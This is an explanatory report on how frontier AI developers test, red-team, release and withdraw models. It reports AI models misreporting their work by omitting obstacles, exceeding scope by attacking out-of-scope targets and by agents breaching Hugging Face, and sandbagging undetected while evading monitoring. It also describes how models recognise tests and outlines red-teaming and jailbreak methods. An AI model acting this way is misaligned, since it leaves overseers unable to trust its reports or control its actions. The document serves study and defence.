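# How frontier AI developers evaluate, release and withdraw models: red-teaming, the authority to roll back, and documentation

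## Frontier models, release decisions and the safeguards around them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before a release, the company tests what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, then decides whether to let the public use it. After release, the company may change, restrict or withdraw the model.

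The term "frontier model" has had more than one definition. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, it meant a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. An older OpenAI definition, quoted by MediaNama, covered models that might have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under the Seoul definition, a model stops being a frontier model once newer ones overtake it, even though its capabilities have not changed. Some laws use another criterion, the amount of computing power used in training.

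### Testing, safeguards and the risk that remains

Many developers work under a safety framework, a published policy on how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. These policies center on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The company defines the thresholds in advance and commits to having stronger protections in place once a model reaches one.

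To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test abilities that bear on severe harm. For example, a tester might check whether the model can break into a well-defended practice network without human help. Such a test is only a proxy for the real danger. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new legal duties, staff decide in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. A high score does not prove that it has, and the final finding is a judgment based on all the evidence.

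A low score can also mislead, because one test may not show everything a model can do. Developers can draw out more of a model's abilities with better prompts, tools or extra training, which is called elicitation. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model attempt a task several times and keeping the best answer. It thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities as a result. OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

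In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the developer can fix or weigh the failures. A red-teamer may spend days trying to persuade a model to give an answer it should refuse. Red-teamers can also target the systems around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the closed environment where it trains new ones.

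A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability. Anthropic gave examples in its October 2024 plans: vetting partners who need a model with fewer restrictions, programs that scan questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough scans later, and a procedure for fixing gaps as they are found.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after safeguards are in place, since no set of safeguards removes all of it. If a filter stops nearly every request for help with a weapon, the residual risk comes from the few that get through and the harm they could do. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds an acceptable level unless further measures reduce that risk. It also records why it accepts the remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The framework sets a threshold for severe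 harm (more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but does not specify what probability of such harm the company would accept.

### The life of a model

During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, first using very large quantities of text and then using techniques that refine the model for particular kinds of work. The developer also saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, which testers can examine before training ends. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that capability gains come increasingly from the later techniques. Testers may therefore learn little about the finished model from an early checkpoint.

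Formal safety documents for the training stage are recent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI described as an aspiration that this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. By mid-November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

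The developer's own staff then use the model for practical work, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released outside the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the findings. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited staff use of a model built for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure, none of which its pre-deployment evaluations had caught. The company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

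Developers often release a model in steps. A limited release gives access to selected testers or customers, and a general release gives access to anyone who signs up or pays. At each step, the developer has to decide whether the safeguards suit the larger group of users. At or near release, it usually publishes a system card, a public report on the model's testing and safeguards.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the finding obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which includes sections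 on internal deployment and on outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held it back because it wanted the model to be better at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

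*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding in that card that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor reporting to users had counted against GPT-6.1, which OpenAI withheld, yet some weakness of the same sort did not stop the release of GPT-6.2. The fault may well have been worse in GPT-6.1, but the quoted passage compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so we can't tell from it.

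After releasing a model, the developer must decide which changes are large enough to require new tests. Under its governance framework, OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. For each of its most capable models, it considers every six months whether to revise the report on the model's risks. It can leave the report unchanged if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European rules. When the developer finally retires a model, it stops running it and moves customers to a successor.

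### Why release is hard to govern

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, customers reach the Astra models through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a programming interface. The models are hosted, so the weights stay under OpenAI's control. The developer of a hosted model can tighten a filter, cut off a customer or replace the model at any time. If an update turns out badly, the developer can carry out a rollback, which restores an earlier version. The same control makes outside checking harder, because an evaluator's finding holds for the version tested, and customers may be using a different one a week later.

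The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, which lets researchers study the model closely and find its flaws more easily. But once copies circulate, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll them all back or ensure that they all receive safety updates. The report describes broad agreement that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much publication raises or lowers a danger compared with what existing models and other technologies already permit. Developers have to assess marginal risk before they publish weights, whereas the developer of a hosted model can still correct a mistake after release if someone notices it.

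Dangerous capabilities are hard to notice because the developer holds most of the evidence and both runs and pays for most of the tests. Late in 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' progress in predicting text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the figures came from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a developer who looks for a dangerous capability in good faith could miss it.

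The developer also gains from releasing a model and loses by delaying it. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that competition can also promote safety, because when recruits choose a company for a responsible practice, its rivals take an interest in that practice. He bases this on his own experience of hiring, and he grants that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

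Any system for governing model releases has to specify who tests the model, who can stop it, and who can check what the developer did.

- Developers build the models, run most of the tests and take the decision to release.
- Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test models and study their risks on behalf of the state.
- Independent evaluators examine models or the developer's evidence from outside the company. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them in 2026 (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
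- Regulators and public prosecutors, such as the European Commission and the attorney general of California, enforce the law against developers.

### From company policy to law

The companies wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, though OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal for responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, had four risk levels. MediaNama reported at the time that OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only at "high" or below. Those limits applied to the risk left after safeguards, whereas the "Critical" finding on Astra, which was on sale in 2026, concerned the model's capability and at that time called for stronger safeguards.

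Governments also sought promises from the companies. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let their systems be tested before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of the four had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute access for this testing. A month later, in Seoul, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to manage severe risks from their models, be accountable for doing so and be open about their methods. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the pledge but told Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

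The pledges did at least lead more companies to write frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond legal requirements.

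A company can rewrite its own policy, and both leading developers have done so repeatedly. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the categories of capability that the company tracks from four to three. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised the new text three times by the end of May. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced another rewrite in August because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that it had mostly drawn up in 2023. Such revisions may correct a rule that testing has shown to be unworkable, or they may relax one that has begun to constrain the company, and readers cannot tell which from the version number alone.

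By November 2026 the debate had shifted to what the law should require. That month California sued OpenAI over incidents that included a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. Hours later OpenAI proposed its own plan, which would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing agreed levels of capability. InfoCom points out that the plan leaves open how those limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

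## How developers test capabilities before release

A law that ties safeguards to capability levels works only if someone can tell when a model has reached a given level. OpenAI set out its method for this in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and the GPT-6 Astra system card describes how the company applied it in the summer of 2026.

### From automated tests to a judgment

OpenAI applies the procedure to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless its existing safeguards deal with the risk. This includes every frontier model it plans to release and any agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, even one that only staff will use. The procedure also covers major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Smaller updates are covered only if the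 model's abilities have risen by an unexpectedly large amount. An update could therefore go untested if nobody notices the rise, because the tests that would measure it are not compulsory until someone does.

OpenAI runs each covered model through scalable evaluations, which are automated tests it can repeat at every release. For each test, OpenAI sets a warning score in advance, which it calls an indicative threshold.

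The biology tests for Astra are a good example. The "High" threshold in biology is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI thinks hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it asks the model to find faults in laboratory work and compares the answers with those of human experts. For three of the four tests, the indicative threshold is roughly the score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. For the test of tacit knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn. OpenAI reported these results:

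| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only after the adjustment for refusals. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, but said that studies of whether the model helps people in a real laboratory might change that conclusion.

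Such a study is one kind of deep dive, which OpenAI uses to check what its automated tests suggest. Deep dives are slower and more expensive than those tests, and can also involve red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists, or tests by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group receives the automated results in a Capabilities Report and can ask for a deep dive or decide without one.

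The group makes an overall judgment that also considers how sound the tests were. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model has not reached High or Critical capability and recommend no further action. Automated tests therefore carry the most weight when scores are low, because the group may then investigate no further.

The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for containing almost nothing about the tests themselves, which readers have to look for in system cards. OpenAI can therefore change a test without changing its policy. For Astra, it replaced two of its three tests for the Critical level in biology with three new ones. The preliminary thresholds for the new tests drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI acknowledged that setting them was difficult. Work on the new tests had begun before OpenAI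 tested Astra, which makes it less likely that the company chose them to suit the model.

### Why OpenAI treats a result as a lower bound

A test is meant to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so testers try to elicit its full capabilities. OpenAI runs the model at its most capable settings with the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and keeps it working through a long task. It tests a version that almost never refuses requests, which it may have to train separately. If the company planned to publish the weights, testers would also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same.

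A single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different prompts or tools, or with more time. People also keep inventing better scaffolding after a release, so a model may become able to do more even though its weights have not changed.

A low score on an automated test cannot strictly rule out a danger, because it does not show the most that a model can do. OpenAI partly addresses this by testing for skills that an attacker would need but that would not be enough on their own. It acknowledges in its governance framework that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Counting refusals as correct answers is a deliberate way to raise the estimate of a model's abilities. Where doubt remained, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over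 the threshold without direct evidence that it was.

### Other approaches: Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies less on scores fixed beforehand. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, using test results as part of the evidence.

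Some of Anthropic's thresholds would be hard to turn into a test score. A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change. Anthropic's staff have to judge this from how research is going, as well as from evaluations.

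For each threat, developers estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. If a model is weak, they can argue that the risk is low by showing that the model is incapable of causing the harm. For more capable models, they need other evidence, such as results from monitoring and tests of the model's tendencies.

Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer to address this by having third parties judge the arguments. Its approach is less affected when a test stops working, as several of OpenAI's did in 2026. OpenAI's approach gives outsiders a number they can hold the company to, although the final judgment does not have to follow it. The two approaches differ less in practice than they appear to, because the company's own staff make the final judgment in both.

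Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, and its early-warning evaluations have alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. This gives the company some time to look more closely and prepare safeguards, though how much depends on how quickly the next model improves.

### The cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra

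OpenAI reached a final rating of Astra's cyber abilities less than four weeks after its first warning about them. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments. The announcement contained no scores. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

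By 1 September OpenAI had run more tests and concluded that Astra met the threshold. One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had met some of these flaws in its training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

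The expert-led runs are more relevant to the definition because they tested whether Astra could attack real, hardened software without help. OpenAI gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). OpenAI's security experts monitored the runs for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also broke through the defenses of an operating system's kernel within 12 hours.

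Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so it is unclear exactly which of them changed the rating. The newer benchmark includes flaws disclosed as late as August, and the browser and kernel runs are the closest match to the first condition. It is a matter of judgment whether two systems chosen by OpenAI, together with Irregular's finds, amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The card's text gives no indicative thresholds for the cyber tests, so readers can't check how far the rating followed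 from the scores. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading where there was doubt. The change in wording mattered less than it might appear, because the company had already tightened its security and paused some work on Astra after the first warning.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cyber abilities for security work. OpenAI planned to add a wider group of defenders later through Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted users.

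OpenAI tested Astra on tasks that asked for demonstration exploits, which defenders write to check that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them under standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. In a separate evaluation of advanced cyber requests, many outside the program's purpose, it fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. The restrictions limit what the system will do for a given user, but they don't remove the ability that led to its rating.

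According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or Codex, a user might have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API would stop.

### What can make a result wrong

Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In the test of tacit biological knowledge, Astra refused so many questions that it scored 63.3% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as correct. The indicative threshold was 80%, so whether Astra passed depended on how refusals were counted. Ending a test too early can also understate a model's ability. OpenAI's experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped the browser run after a day.

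Testers may not have enough time. Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage in Astra, with fast access to the model and its reasoning for two of those days. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete some of its planned tests of whether monitors would catch misbehavior. Because short tests tend to miss abilities, developers have reason to take an early warning seriously, as OpenAI did in August after only a few days of evaluation.

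A test becomes saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. OpenAI retired two older cyber tests for this reason and considered retiring two of the biology tests in the table above. ExploitBench is now saturated too, since Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tried. Replacement tests can become saturated almost immediately. OpenAI first used SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, in Astra's card, and the model solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts.

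Some tests contain mistakes. In a test of protein binding, earlier checkpoints inferred how many correct answers to expect from a variable name in the test environment. OpenAI also found that the public grading program for another cyber test could not reliably identify which flaw a model had exploited, and it improved the grading. Nearly three weeks after Astra's release, the company corrected the model's results on a health benchmark because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

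A test result may also come from a different version of the model than the one customers use. For capability tests this is partly deliberate, because an unrestricted version should show more of what the model can do. OpenAI noted that the cyber results it published on 1 September came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers do not have. However, an unrestricted version does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, so OpenAI reported the higher figure.

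A gap between the tested and released versions is harder to justify for tests of behavior, because small changes in training can alter how a model behaves. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra. The product may also change after release. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### Models that recognize a test

Researchers check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs that it has recognized a test. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehavior it saw as substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is.

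OpenAI tried to make its own test more realistic by having Astra continue, in a simulated environment, 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion would miss any case in which a model recognized the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

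Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated cyber challenges that did not specify whether internet access was permitted, the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. The model often considered that the setting might not be real, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and noted that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environments as simulated before causing real incidents.

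Capability tests can also be distorted by sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The system card adds that OpenAI probably couldn't catch such behavior reliably. Sandbagging hardly affects the cyber rating, since a model can't fake a working exploit by holding back. It matters more for the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, both of which depend on the model having tried. Under OpenAI's framework, testers who face sandbagging should find a way to elicit the model's real ability or use a cautious upper estimate.

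### Who runs the tests

OpenAI's staff run the automated tests, and they supervised the browser and kernel runs. The main text of the OpenAI framework puts the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, in charge of the process. It does not give the size of the testing teams or require testers to report to someone outside the product organization. Employees can ask for a summary of the results, and the advisory group can choose to seek an independent opinion on the evidence.

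Outside organizations contribute to some of OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI chooses which tests to run and interprets the scores. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, supplied the virology questions, and the biotechnology companies Dyno Therapeutics and Velocity Bio provided the basis for two of the biological design tests. Several of the design tests use unpublished experimental results, which the model is much less likely to have seen in training.

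At Anthropic, internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. Anthropic's policy does not require these experts to be separate from the teams that build or sell the model. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, including to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of it. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review does not examine whether the experts' conclusions were right.

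## Red-teaming: who attacks a model, with what access, and what it shows

Red-teamers start from a harm and look for any route to it, including routes nobody has written a test for, whereas testers in a capability evaluation give the model prepared tasks. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers for its frontier releases since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how. Microsoft has had an in-house AI red team since 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

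### From threat model to handover

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause which harm, and how. OpenAI's staff choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then widen or narrow the list. Microsoft's team starts with the possible damage and works backward to the ways someone could cause it. Its threat models record the system, the person the testers are imitating, that person's methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. The person need not be hostile; in one operation, testers wrote to a chatbot as users in distress to see how it would respond. The team also considers where customers will use a model, since an error in a summary of patient records can do more damage than one in a short story.

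The organizers then choose the testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias mattered more. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, worked on successive versions of GPT-4o for several months before its launch.

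The version of the model that testers receive affects what they can find. An early version without safeguards gives some idea of the underlying risk, but it is harder to use. A later version lets testers check whether refusals and filters hold, though it may still lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the product. Only the released product has all of these protections, and by then the public can use it too. The interface also affects what testers find, because those with API access can run many prompts, while those using the consumer product see what an ordinary customer would see.

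Testers receive written instructions covering what the model can do, which safeguards it has, which risks to concentrate on and how to record what they find. OpenAI often leaves the instructions open-ended when looking for new risks and makes them more specific when testing a known one.

The wording of these instructions can change the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They collected 100 attack prompts from the same attacking model for each of the 45 versions and ran every prompt against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific instructions both led to more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also led to more successes, and those that defined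 the harm led to fewer.

The result for specificity is firmer because the researchers varied specificity themselves. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so some other feature of those texts might explain the difference. The attackers were also models, although the original instructions were written for people.

Testers record each prompt and response, the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the response breaks it. If no policy applies, they may write one or change how they want the model to behave. Microsoft uses language models to grade simple cases, such as hate speech, but relies on specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Ahmad and colleagues expect grading to get harder as models improve, because judges will need more expertise.

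Red teams often don't fix the problems they find. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them. The company attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models in repeated rounds. Retesting the original failure once is not enough, because a fix can introduce a new risk.

OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can repeat at later releases. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own, then used another GPT-4 program to check that the system refused or safely rewrote the forbidden ones. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI used their data to build a safeguard against this and a test for it. Such tests show whether a repair covers the reported failure and others like it, but they can't show that a new kind of attack would fail.

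The findings then go to the people who advise on release. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can use red-team results as evidence in a Safeguards Report, which also estimates the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group may recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. OpenAI arranges outside tests of its safeguards only if it considers them warranted and good testers are available. OpenAI's G7 report says that the reviewers of test results include model developers and product teams, and that they prioritize problems partly by feasibility, so some of the people deciding what to fix first also have an interest in the launch.

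### In-house teams, contracted experts, bounties and automation

A developer can have its own staff attack a model, contract outside experts to do so, offer the public a bounty for successful attacks, or use programs to generate the attacks. The table roughly compares these approaches.

| Attackers | Cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Continuing salaries | Knows the system and can start early, but has limited time and expertise | Low, since the testers work for the developer |
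| Contracted experts | High, and seldom public | Deep in the fields the developer selects | Partial, since the developer chooses the testers and their access |
| Public bounty | Mainly prizes for successful attacks | Many people of very uneven skill | Testers choose their methods, but the developer sets the target and the rules |
| Automated red-teaming | Low for each attempt | Very many variations on the harms in the instructions | Depends on who writes the instructions and grades the results |

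Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises from public reports. They found that an in-house team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be readier to recommend it but often have no power to enforce it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts still make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. They also point out that some testers have their own research or business interests, and that early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage.

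Time limits also affect coverage. In two of the six exercises, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stick to the harms that were easiest to produce, so they may not have tried more difficult attacks. Organizations usually published what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts, so it is hard to say how much more an expert exercise costs.

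Automation makes each attempt cheaper. In tests of software agents, *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports a generation cost of at most $0.10 per successful attack after 1,500 samples. The successful attacks also covered more combinations of risk and strategy as the number of samples grew. But people had drawn up the categories that were combined, and a program can work through a list of harms without finding one that the list omits. Someone also has to decide which successful attacks matter.

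Microsoft divided the work in a similar way when it had too many products to test by hand. Its team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores the responses, and left people to choose priorities, recognize new kinds of harm and judge specialist material. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also favors combining automation with human oversight, on the grounds that manual testing is slow, expensive and inconsistent.

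Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, measured the difference on Crucible, a free platform built by Dreadnode, the company they work for. Its users try to get past the protections of practice systems built on language models. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. The researchers classified each session as manual or automated with a set of simple rules, a trained classifier and two language models that acted as judges. They then counted how often a user who tried a challenge eventually solved it:

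- Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried.
- Users who relied on automation for some or all of their sessions solved 69.5%.
- Within the automated group, the rate was 76.9% with automation alone and 63.1% with a mixture of automated and manual sessions.

The gap is large, but it doesn't show that automation caused the extra successes. Only 347 user-challenge pairs involved automation, and the people who wrote programs may have been more skilled or determined. The rules also labeled any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated and any session of 10 or fewer as manual. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8, so the study partly compares making many attempts with making few.

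Manual work looked faster, with successful solutions taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues warn that this difference also reflects selection, since few people would write a program for a challenge they could solve by hand in minutes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the human average. Comparing the number of attempts is also inconclusive, because a program may need far more attempts than a person and still finish sooner.

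The same mix of skill makes a public bounty hard to interpret. OpenAI's framework lists the results of jailbreak bounties, which reward people for getting a model to help with things it should refuse, as possible evidence that safeguards are robust. A winning entry reveals a weakness, usually for little money, but if nobody wins, the reason may be that few capable people tried.

On Crucible, 41.1% of users never solved any challenge, and one user made more than a sixth of all attempts. Only 14 of the 311 people who tried the hardest challenge solved it. If 20 people drawn at random from those 311 had tried it for a bounty, there would have been about a 40% chance that none of them solved it.

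### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send a model *n* randomly chosen messages and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For small values of *p*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

With 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion messages. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean trials. Small samples allow much weaker conclusions. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times. A fault that never appeared in those 50 images could still affect about 6% of all images generated from that prompt.

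The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the messages the model will receive in use, and that the graders notice every failure. If the graders notice only half, the bound doubles. For ordinary customers, who run into failures by accident, a large sample of realistic messages may meet these conditions closely enough.

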